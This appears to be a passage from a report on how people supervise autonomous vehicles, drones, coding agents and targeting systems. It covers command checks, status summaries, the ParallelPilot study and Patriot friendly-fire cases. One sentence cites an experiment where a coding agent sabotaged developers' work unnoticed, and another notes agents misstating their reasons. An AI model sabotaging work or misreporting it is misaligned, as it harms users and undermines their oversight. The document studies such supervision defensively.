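Software can catch some errors after the supervisor clicks and before the vehicle moves. In letters to Markey, Tesla said that its system checks the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting a remote command, and May Mobility said that its system blocks expired commands. An expiry time matters for school buses because a driver can switch on the signals at any moment. An agent's "No" should lapse within seconds, and the car should look again before it moves.

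The car can also compare the operator's answer with its own evidence. If its cameras detect what may be a flashing red light and the operator answers "No", the car should send the picture back with the light marked and ask the operator to confirm. Whether this would have helped in Austin depends on what the car's software detected, which Waymo has not made public.

The check on an agent's answer has to be stricter when the answer would make the vehicle do something riskier. If an agent is asked whether a school bus has its signals on, a wrong "No" sends the car past the children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily.

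### Do machine checks weaken human authority?

Such checks let a machine question or refuse a person's instruction, but an organisation employs supervisors because its machines misjudge unusual scenes. The same misjudgement could make a car refuse a correct order. A police officer on the phone might want the car moved out of an ambulance's way, but the software might keep it in place because it cannot identify a shadow. Supervisors may also look less carefully if they expect the machine to catch their mistakes.

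It may also be unclear who is accountable for the result. Koopman argues that companies describe remote staff as having no safety role because the computer is driving, although a computer can't be accountable. If a person gives bad advice and the machine accepts it, blame can be shifted from either one to the other.

Supervisors lose little authority if some instructions are checked more than others. An instruction to stop should take effect at once, provided that stopping is safe. An instruction that moves a vehicle out of its holding state should trigger a single question, shown with the evidence against the instruction. The supervisor can then confirm the instruction and log a reason, or call in someone senior. Outright refusal makes sense only for dangers that the vehicle can measure better than a remote supervisor, such as a pedestrian a metre in front of it. Under these rules, the Austin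 agent could still have sent the car past the bus, but might first have had to view an image of the stop arm.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible when its computer accepts bad advice. He warns against blaming remote staff instead, because they may have had little time or information. His rule gives manufacturers a reason to build good checks without taking any decision away from the supervisor.

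The objection still applies where the machine's evidence is poor. An organisation can identify those situations by reviewing each case in which the vehicle questioned or refused an instruction and recording whether the instruction was correct. A check that catches one dangerous error for every three needless delays may be well worth keeping near a school bus. If the check mostly delays cars that are blocking ambulances, the organisation should loosen it in those cases.

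## Writing summaries of history and status

A supervisor who returns to a vehicle after several minutes has to catch up before making a decision. Software can help prevent ill-informed interventions by writing a status summary of what the vehicle is doing now and a history summary of what it has done and what has changed since the supervisor last looked. Busy supervisors will often decide from these short summaries alone, so a bad summary can also cause an ill-informed intervention.

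### What a returning supervisor needs to know

Take the survey drone that was six kilometres out with 40 percent of its battery left when the wind turned. Suppose it is photographing 40 pylons on a power line and nobody has looked at it for 14 minutes. The supervisor needs to learn seven things:

- the drone's goal
- its present state, and how old the latest readings are
- what has changed since the last look
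- what the software has already tried, and whether it worked
- what the software is uncertain about
- what the drone will do next if nobody intervenes
- how long the supervisor has left to decide

A screen of live readings shows only the present state. A battery reading of 40 percent doesn't show whether the battery is draining faster than planned, or whether the drone can still get home if it flies for another five minutes. Live readings also don't show which fixes have already failed, so a supervisor may use up the remaining time by ordering one of them again.

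### What 27 experts asked for

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, asked 27 experts who worked with uncrewed vehicles what a future supervisor would need. They held the interviews in three stages over four months in 2012, and each stage built on the results of the one before.

In the first stage, six experts corrected a draft chart of the tasks of the people who fly a vehicle, operate its sensors and command its mission. The chart divided these tasks into monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do.

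In the second stage, 13 experts from a drone company marked how much of each task software already did and how much it should do in about 20 years, when one person would manage several vehicles on several missions. They marked most existing tasks as done entirely by people. In their future version, software took over much of the detecting and assessing, while people kept a larger part in the decisions. The supervisor would then decide about problems that software had found and assessed, and so would depend on how well the software described them.

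In the third stage, eight trainers from a US Air Force drone school separated the facts in those descriptions that they would need immediately from those they would be willing to look up. They consistently wanted to see the general type of problem and its severity at once, but they were willing to look up exact figures, such as how long the problem had lasted and how long it would probably continue.

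These answers support a short summary with the details one click away. The time left to decide should still go at the top, because a supervisor who doesn't know there is a deadline has no reason to look it up.

#### Where the displays failed

Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, received an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was prioritizing speed and would return to the right altitude by itself. At other times, the speed lever was not fully forward, to save fuel, and the aircraft would not correct itself. The alert was the same in both cases. The system held the information needed to tell them apart, but pilots had to collect it from separate screens. Adding "will correct itself" to the alert in the first case would have saved them the search.

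The displays also showed current values with little indication of how they had changed, so operators wrote starting values on the screen with a dry-erase marker and compared later readings with them, in effect making their own history summary. One pilot trainer told Cook and Smallman that about 90 percent of training felt like developing and teaching such work-arounds.

The interviews are good evidence about the displays of 2012, because the experts had worked with them. They are weaker evidence about future needs, because none of the experts had done the future job and nobody tested whether the facts they asked for would lead to better decisions. Cook and Smallman avoided asking the experts to choose between display designs, because their own earlier research had found that people's intuitions about displays are unreliable.

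### From a log to a few lines

A drone that records 13 health readings once a second produces 10,920 numbers in 14 minutes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents write six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Nobody can follow several logs like these directly, so software has to condense them.

A summary can contain only what the log supports, so besides sensor readings, the log should record the commands the drone received, what its software decided and why, and the result of each attempted remedy. If the log contains only readings, the operator can learn from the summary that the drone is flying lower but not why.

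The software then selects what has changed since the supervisor last looked. Counting from the last instruction they gave the drone, or the last summary they confirmed reading, is safer than counting from when they last opened the drone's page, because they may have turned away at once. The software also has to examine the whole period instead of comparing only its start and end. Otherwise, an engine that overheated three times and cooled down again would seem unchanged. The summary should include any change that could alter the supervisor's decision.

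Urgency determines the order, and it depends on time as well as severity. One useful measure is the time left to decide minus the time needed to make the decision. If drone 4 has four minutes left and a supervisor needs 80 seconds to help it, the supervisor has to start within 2 minutes and 40 seconds. If drone 2 has a more serious fault but can wait half an hour, drone 4 should come first.

The software can put the result into words by filling in templates or using a language model. Templates are predictable but can't describe events that nobody foresaw. A language model can describe almost anything, but its summaries can include events that did not happen.

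*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for vineyard robots that limits what the language model has to do. A planning program works out the steps, and a task manager carries them out and records the state of the vineyard. The language model turns the plan into text and uses the record to answer questions about past, present and future actions. The planning program can also list a bunch of grapes as "unknown" instead of ripe or unripe, so the system doesn't have to guess when information is missing.

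The language model can still misreport the record, so ordinary code should copy exact values, such as times and battery levels, straight from the log into the summary.

Finally, each statement should link to the chart, image or log entry that supports it. The link should open at the moment the statement describes, because a supervisor with four minutes left can't search a 14-minute recording.

### The same drone, summarised well and badly

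At 14:16, a good summary of the survey drone might read:

> - Drone 4 at 14:16: a supervisor needs to decide by 14:20 whether to send it home. After that, the battery may not last.
> - Goal: photograph 40 pylons. It has finished 25.
> - Now: it is six kilometres from home with 40 percent battery.
> - Changed since 14:02: the wind turned at 14:05 and will slow the flight home.
> - Tried: it began flying lower at 14:11, but power use did not fall.
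> - Uncertain: the 14:20 limit relies on one wind sensor. The flight plan still uses this morning's forecast, which gives a limit of 14:31.
> - Next: it will continue to the remaining pylons unless a supervisor orders a return.

A misleading summary could come from the same log:

> Drone 4 is making good progress and has photographed 25 of 40 pylons. It detected a change in the wind and flew lower to save power. A camera fault at 14:08 cleared by itself. The battery is at 40 percent, which is enough for the flight home.

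The misleading version reads more smoothly, and every fact in it is correct at 14:16. But its last sentence may no longer be true by 14:20, and nothing in the text shows that there is a decision to make. "Flew lower to save power" implies that the remedy worked. The camera fault no longer matters and takes up space that should have gone to the deadline.

An organisation should measure the accuracy and completeness of summaries separately. Accuracy is the share of a summary's statements that the log supports, and completeness is the share of the facts needed for the decision that the summary includes.

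The misleading version of the summary makes six factual statements, all correct, so its accuracy is 100 percent and it would pass a check that looked only for false statements. Its completeness is zero because it omits all five facts on which the decision depends: the deadline, the headwind on the way home, the failed remedy, the disagreement between the two time limits, and the drone's plan to continue.

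### An experiment with coding agents

Long and colleagues tested a set of supervision tools, including machine-written summaries, on developers who run several AI coding agents at once. The researchers first interviewed 14 developers experienced in this work. Half kept text files of each agent's decisions and results. One had forgotten what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it. The signals that developers missed most often were errors and questions from agents.

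The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which runs beside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another or change the same file. A logger keeps the full record of each agent's work, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a one-line summary. A dashboard displays the one-line summaries, and an agent's card blinks if the agent has been inactive for a long time, hit an error or asked a question. When an agent reports that it has finished, the developer must confirm this before the task counts as done.

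Sixteen developers from one company each had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on one small app with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to complete six tasks on another app with an ordinary coding assistant. The researchers varied which tool developers used first and which app they used it on. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
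| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Rating: noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Rating: mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Rating: feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Rating: success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
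| Rating: trust in the agents' output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

With ParallelPilot, the developers completed 63 percent more tasks per minute and used about one more agent at peak. Fourteen of them finished all six tasks, compared with eight using the ordinary tools. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them.

The developers did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent that was going wrong. An experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. But when asked which set-up made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers reported no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

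The interviews suggest a reason. Developers who tracked agents by hand had to keep reminding themselves what each one was doing, which was tiring but kept them familiar with the work. One developer described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Consistent with these accounts, ratings of awareness of overall progress rose by 2.63 points, while ratings of awareness of what each agent was working on rose by 1.06, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

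#### What caused the gain

The experiment can't show how much the summaries contributed, because ParallelPilot also included planning help, separate work folders and alerts. The developers rated the logs as less useful (5.1 out of 7) than the planning screen (6.6) or the dashboard (6.9). They also watched a five-minute training video before using ParallelPilot, and the video may account for some of the gain.

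The developers did not have to review the code, and the researchers did not measure how well the developers could spot mistakes in it. The faster work may have contained more or fewer errors. The short sessions probably understate the value of a history summary, since people forget less in 20 minutes than in an afternoon.

#### From coding agents to drones

The 63 percent gain is a poor guide to physical systems. Waiting for an answer only delays a coding agent, but it drains a drone's battery. Developers can usually undo a coding agent's changes, but a collision is permanent. Software can also record much of a coding agent's work exactly because it is text, while a drone's log depends on sensors that may be wrong.

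The gap between noticing a problem and knowing how to solve it is more likely to carry over, since the improved drone display that Porat and colleagues tested also helped people notice problems faster but didn't help them work out solutions faster. Organisations therefore shouldn't assume that a summary which helps supervisors notice problems will also help them intervene well.

### Turning robot logs into language

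Descriptions of a robot's movements are harder to check than task counts. In *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs*, Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean (2026) tried to produce such descriptions automatically for five household skills, such as picking up a cup. A model that can interpret images described each camera frame in which the arm was moving, using a list of 16 relations such as "holding" and "in front of". A language model condensed the descriptions from each successful run into one sentence, then combined these sentences into a general description of the skill. It also turned that description into a graph of stages, which software could use to follow later runs.

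The researchers scored the sentences by comparing them with a reference sentence they wrote for each skill. A program converted each machine-written sentence and its reference into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The machine-written sentences generally scored above 0.85.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a plausible invention can score almost as high on this measure as a description of real events. In the comparison test, language models that received the name of the task and the list of relations, but no information from any run, scored between 0.76 and 0.92. They could use general knowledge to describe how a robot picks up a cup. Adding the observations improved the scores significantly in most cases, but often by less than a tenth of a point.

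The measure can also miss errors or penalise correct details. One model's description of picking up a cup included being in front of the cup and holding it but omitted their order, yet that model's summaries for the task averaged 0.97. Another model lost points for correctly writing "counter" where the reference sentence had "placing surface".

Mitrevski and colleagues' sentences describe how a skill normally goes, and similarity is a reasonable rough check for that. But a history summary has to describe how one particular run differed from normal, which a language model can't work out from general knowledge. Checking each statement in the summary against the log takes longer but is a much better test.

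### How summaries fail

Omissions are the hardest errors for a reader to catch because everything in the text may be correct. A fixed layout makes them easier to notice. If every summary has a line for attempted remedies, the software can write "none recorded" when it finds none, and readers can tell that a missing line is an error.

A summary can be wrong even when the language model reports the log accurately, because the log itself may contain an error. In one test by Mitrevski and colleagues, the software classified a cup as already placed before the robot had put it down, probably because another cup was standing on the counter. When a summary reports that a task is finished, the screen should therefore show a recent image of the result.

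Even a correct summary goes out of date. ParallelPilot writes new summary text when an agent's conversation has new entries, so a stalled agent can keep its old summary, and the dashboard checks separately for long inactivity. Similarly, if a drone loses its data link, "photographing pylon 26" may stay on the screen long after it has stopped being true. The summary should show the age of the newest data, not the age of the text, because the software may have written the text much later. It should also fade or disappear after a set time, which might be a few seconds for a car in traffic and longer for a drone circling at a safe height.

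False confidence is a particular problem with explanations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. One developer said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10 percent of the time, but so confident that the error didn't show. Summaries should therefore separate explanations from recorded facts. For example, an operator can confirm from the log that a drone flew lower, but the stated reason, "to save power", may be a guess.

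Estimates of certainty help only if they are reliable. If the software marks 100 statements as 80 percent certain, about 80 of them should be true. An organisation can check this against its past logs.

#### Reading the summary instead of the evidence

Supervisors may stop looking at the evidence altogether. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a record of what it had done. Others skimmed its summary of changes for signs of trouble. One compared the summary with the reasons the agent had given while working, which can only show whether two accounts from the same agent agree. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

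Such shortcuts are understandable when there is a lot of evidence to read and the task is small. One developer who worked on larger systems still read every line. But shortcuts can let serious problems go unnoticed. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted malicious code.

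When a decision can't be undone, the screen should therefore show the key evidence next to the summary, not just a warning or a link. For drone 4, that could be a small chart with the battery level, the power needed to get home in the measured wind, and the point where the two lines cross.

### Text, timelines, alerts and maps

Text works well for explaining reasons and uncertainties, but it is slow to compare across vehicles. The good summary of drone 4 is 92 words long and takes about 23 seconds to read at an average speed of 238 words a minute. Reading summaries of that length for five drones would take nearly two minutes.

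| Format | What it shows well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reasons, failed remedies and uncertainty | Slow to compare across vehicles |
| Timeline | Trends, order of events and deadlines | Often leaves causes unexplained |
| Alert | That one vehicle needs attention now | Can hide changes to other vehicles |
| Attention guidance | Which vehicle to help next | The supervisor may not know why |
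| Map or other spatial display | Positions and possible conflicts | Shows little about history or health |

Timelines can reveal a problem before a reading crosses its alarm limit. Cook and Smallman recommend trend displays because operators who only respond to alerts have less time to diagnose a fault. But a timeline can take up too much attention if it leads people to keep improving the schedule, as the scheduling aid did in the experiment with four strike drones.

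With attention guidance, software recommends the next vehicle or chooses it for the supervisor. Crandall and Cummings found that letting the computer choose made people spend a little longer on each vehicle. A short reason beside the recommendation, such as "four minutes left to turn back", might save some of that time. The screen should also show the next few vehicles in the queue so that the supervisor can notice a bad ranking.

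Spatial displays are useful for questions that are slow to answer from text, such as whether two drones are heading for the same landing pad, but they don't remove the limits on attention. Even with FleetScape, the spatial display that Xu and colleagues built for building-inspection drones, pilots were less aware of drone status with 10 drones than with 5.

The formats can be combined. For drone 4, an alert could show the deadline, a click could open the text beside the battery chart, and a map could show the route home. None of these studies compared all five formats on the same task, so an organisation has to test the combination it plans to use.

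### Testing a summary before people rely on it

The first test compares summaries with logs from past incidents. People who know the work should study each log and list the facts needed for the decision before they see the summary, because otherwise they may accept the software's selection of facts without noticing what is missing. They can then score the summary's accuracy and completeness, and separately count the errors that would have changed the decision.

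The organisation should also have the same language model write summaries from the mission plan alone, without the log. These correspond to the descriptions that Mitrevski and colleagues produced from little more than the name of a task. If supervisors decide just as well with these summaries, the ones written with the log give them no useful information about what happened.

A tester can also check whether the summary helps by timing how long supervisors take to catch up on a drone they haven't been watching. Some supervisors get the summary and others get only the usual screen. The tester compares the two groups' times and decisions, and can judge the decisions against those of experts who had the full log and no time limit.

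#### Planted errors

Tests that use only correct summaries can't show whether supervisors would notice a wrong one. The organisation should therefore put errors into some of the test summaries. The screen must show enough evidence to reveal each error, or the test will measure guessing.

| Planted error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a failed remedy | The altitude chart shows that the drone has already flown lower |
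| It reports an unfinished task as finished | The latest image shows the task incomplete |
| It keeps old text after the data link fails | The newest reading is four minutes old |
| It gives another drone's battery level | The battery chart shows a different figure |
| It presents a guess as a fact | The linked log shows two conflicting estimates |

As with staged vehicle failures, the errors should be rare. For example, 20 supervisors could each read 150 summaries, with errors in three of them. That gives 60 errors in 3,000 summaries, or 2 percent. The test should use replayed logs or a simulator, so that nobody acts on a false summary of a real vehicle.

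If the supervisors catch 45 of the 60 errors, the detection rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 84 percent. Suppose the software makes a serious error in one summary out of 50 in normal service. At that detection rate, supervisors would miss a quarter of these errors, so one summary in 200 would mislead its reader, or about one a day for a team that reads 200 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the team uses the summaries to decide. One misleading summary a day may be tolerable for a fleet of delivery robots that can stop safely, but not for aircraft carrying passengers.

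The tester should also count how often supervisors reject correct summaries and how long their checks take. Someone who opened every log would catch most of the errors but save no time. If supervisors miss too many errors, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. Moving the relevant chart or image next to the text is a better remedy, and the organisation can test the new layout with a new set of errors.

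It should repeat the tests after every change to the language model or the log format. An updated model may leave out different facts while its summaries read as smoothly as before.

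## Presenting target identifications

A target identification is a machine-written summary reduced to a label, such as "hostile missile" or "injured person". The supervisor may have only a minute to decide whether to fire at the object or send rescuers to it. If the label is wrong, the supervisor can kill people on their own side or leave an injured person to die.

### How a landing aircraft became a missile

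Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The software assigned the symbol based on the aircraft's flight path and other features. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery also queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies automatically to show an aircraft is friendly, and got no reply. The crew had about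 a minute to decide, and they fired.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the air traffic. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have changed the label if the battery's crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing.

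US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had a minute, longer than the 15-second veto window in Patriot's automatic mode, and the British summary describes them as launching the missile, so they did not merely fail to veto it in time. A longer window would not have helped them see that the label was wrong.

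### What an identification should carry

The Patriot crew had a label and one check on it, the transponder query. A fuller identification has six parts.

| Part | What the supervisor learns from it | What it could have shown about the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What the software takes the object to be | Anti-radiation missile |
| Evidence | Which observations led to the label | Descending towards the battery, no transponder reply |
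| Rival labels | What else would fit the same observations | Friendly aircraft coming in to land with a broken transponder |
| Confidence and track record | How sure the software is, and how often such labels have been right | Criteria much broader than the known threat from Iraq |
| Age | When the newest reading arrived, and whether the label is changing | Flight path still changing, so the label may change too |
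| Independence | Whether the observations come from separate sources | One battery's radar and one query, with no view from headquarters |

The most useful addition to a target label is probably the strongest alternative label, shown with the fact that would distinguish the two, so the supervisor knows what to look for. Each observation about the Tornado fitted a missile, which made that label look well supported, but each also fitted a friendly aircraft in trouble. The distinguishing fact was whether the object kept coming straight at the battery.

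"No reply" is weaker evidence of an enemy than it looks, because a friend with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. A screen should also distinguish "no reply" from "not asked", because the battery could not send the second type of query.

Two observations can have the same cause. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason the transponder did not reply. If that failure disabled the whole device, both types of query would have gone unanswered, and a screen showing two missing replies would have made one fault look like two pieces of evidence.

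When a crew has only a minute, the first screen should show the target's label, the strongest alternative label, the age of the data and the time left.

### Why "95 percent" misleads

Confidence is the hardest part of an identification to present well because the same number can mean very different things. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contacts are hostile and the rest harmless, and the classifier, the software that assigns the labels, is right 95 percent of the time on each kind.

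| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 19 of the 20 hostile contacts. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, or 5 percent. So only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct.

A supervisor who sees "95%" beside a flag will probably read it as the chance that the object is hostile, and expect three or four mistakes among the 68 flags, when there are actually 49. If the supervisor fired at every flagged object, most of the people hit would be harmless.

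The 95 percent is the share of hostile objects that the software flags. The supervisor needs to know the share of flagged objects that are hostile, which also depends on the base rate (how common hostile objects are).

Before the flag, the odds that a contact is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The classifier flags 95 percent of hostile contacts and 5 percent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. The odds are then 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 percent.

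A manufacturer can report a misleading confidence figure without intending to mislead. If it tests the classifier on 500 hostile and 500 harmless objects, and 475 of the 500 objects flagged as hostile are hostile, then "95 percent confident" correctly describes each flag in that test. Where only 2 percent of contacts are hostile, 28 percent of the same software's flags are right. Confidence scores therefore need checking against results from the place where people will use the software, and again when conditions change.

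A better display would replace "95%" with a statement such as "about 28 in 100 flags like this have been correct here". It should also give the number of past cases, since a rate based on 10 flags is very uncertain.

#### A second source

A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is also right 95 percent of the time on each kind and flags the same object, the odds rise by another factor of 19, to 361 to 49, a probability of 88 percent. But if the second screen only repeats the first sensor's data, the probability is still 28 percent. The operator can't tell these two cases apart unless the display shows where each label came from.

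#### The base rate over Iraq

The real base rate in 2003 was far lower than in this example. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. At that ratio, fewer than one in 200 of the imagined classifier's flags would be correct.

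Patriot was much more accurate than that. It shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and an American F/A-18, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Yet *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculates that those two made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, a very low error rate per flight still produced a high error rate per engagement.

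#### When the object may need rescuing

The same figures lead to a different decision in search and rescue. Suppose drones with heat cameras find 1,000 warm spots on a mountainside, 20 of which are people, and 68 of the spots are flagged. Sending a team to every flagged spot finds 19 people and wastes 49 trips. This is worth doing if leaving a person behind is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wasted trip, and it almost always is.

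The greater worry is the person among the 932 spots that the software didn't flag. If the screen hides those images, nobody can find that person. Keeping the images available, with the most doubtful first, lets a supervisor review them once the urgent cases are being handled. Reviewing all 932 would take about 78 minutes at five seconds an image.

A rescue service can therefore act on weak identifications, while a decision to fire needs strong ones. Software built for one task should not keep its identification threshold when it is used for the other.

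### The order that fired a missile

The F/A-18 shootdown on 2 April 2003 shows how a safeguard can fail when people misunderstand what the system will do next. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the F/A-18 and Tornado shootdowns for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes what happened after the loss of the Tornado.

Commanders left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently to give people a second look at each target. No launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

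Then radar interference produced a false track, which the software labelled a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to find. Its seeker locked on to the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

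An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that false targets could appear on Patriot screens when batteries operated near each other. The list of possible labels for a target should therefore include "no real object". Two neighbouring batteries might agree on a target only because they are interfering with each other. The control that returned a launcher to "ready" also needed a plain warning that the launcher would then fire at the current target.

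### What crews learned to trust

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising general types of threat and covered too little about false alarms or the particular threat from Iraq. A crew that trains mostly on alarms that turn out to be real attacks learns the wrong base rate and will expect a missile whenever the symbol appears.

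According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already exposed the software's mistakes in classifying objects, but operator training did not include this information. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army's board judged the system too lethal for people trained to such a limited standard. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

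This history suggests that crews need to learn when the software fails as well as how to operate it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites advice that training should cover how reliable a system is, why it makes mistakes and when mistakes are more likely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot exercises to include confusing situations and surprises.

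The Army changed some of this. By 2017, according to Hawley, trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. But training was not much longer, and operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Experiments with targeting aids

Accidents can't show how often people follow wrong advice, because investigators rarely study cases where someone rejected it. Experimenters can control when the advice is wrong.

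*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant saw 10 pictures of aircraft with parts hidden, and had seven or 10 seconds per picture to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile.

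After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They read that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians. The paper gives two sets of overall rates: 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in its summary tables, and 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its main comparison. In both sets, the cadets' rate was roughly 60 percent of the civilians'.

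The cadets also switched significantly more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was not (4.6 percent). Whether it was described as a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Among civilians, neither difference was significant.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, civilians followed wrong advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. Judging by its size, that total seems to include trials with correct advice. If about half the advice was wrong, as the design implies, civilians accepted roughly 18 percent of the wrong recommendations.

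Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as better-calibrated trust and suggest that military education may help. Another explanation for part of the gap is that the civilians were worse at the task and so had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets identified 77 percent. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, so they had had more exposure to AI tools.

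The cadets reacted sensibly to the adviser's description, but their response is harder to call good calibration because the "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in this experiment. A reassuring description can therefore make people follow wrong advice more often, which is a good reason to display measured field results instead of a general statement that the software has passed its tests.

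#### Recommending one answer

An earlier experiment tested ways to help people choose an action after identification. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 students for about an hour and a half, then had them choose which of several missiles in flight to redirect. The students worked from printed mock-ups. One version showed the data for comparing the missiles, and the other also marked the computer's suggestions.

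The researchers concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve people's decisions and could encourage automation bias. In their design, they automated this choice as little as possible, partly because the software could not account for facts outside its data, such as a new intelligence report. The students were not military operators, so the result is better evidence of the risk of showing a ready answer than of how often crews would accept one.

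#### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also distrust correct information. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the correct identification from its combat system. Cummings and colleagues put more weight on a complicated display and how the crew interpreted it. The crew believed the climbing airliner was descending, misread its transponder signal as military and took too little account of the regular airline traffic in the area.

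Both accounts support showing the evidence and the base rate beside the label. A general warning to distrust the software might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made the mistake on the *Vincennes* more likely.

### Human judgement over many weapons

AI now helps armed forces make many more targeting decisions, and make them faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. The system helps identify targets and combines data from many sources, and it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before 2026, a 20-person Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. These figures don't show how long anyone examined each identification or how many identifications were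 wrong.

US policy leaves room for disagreement about how much examination is enough. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise. Older air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered this requirement met when there was little more than a person sitting at the console.

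An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is more specific about understanding. Kahn and colleagues quote its call to train personnel to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to reduce automation bias. The passage leaves open whether one person can make such judgements for 10 weapons at once.

#### A veto is enough

The case for relying on a veto (management by exception) is strongest when many missiles arrive together. A person who had to approve each response would be too slow to prevent deaths. Hawley accepts a high level of automation for such attacks. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board reports that none caused damage or deaths.

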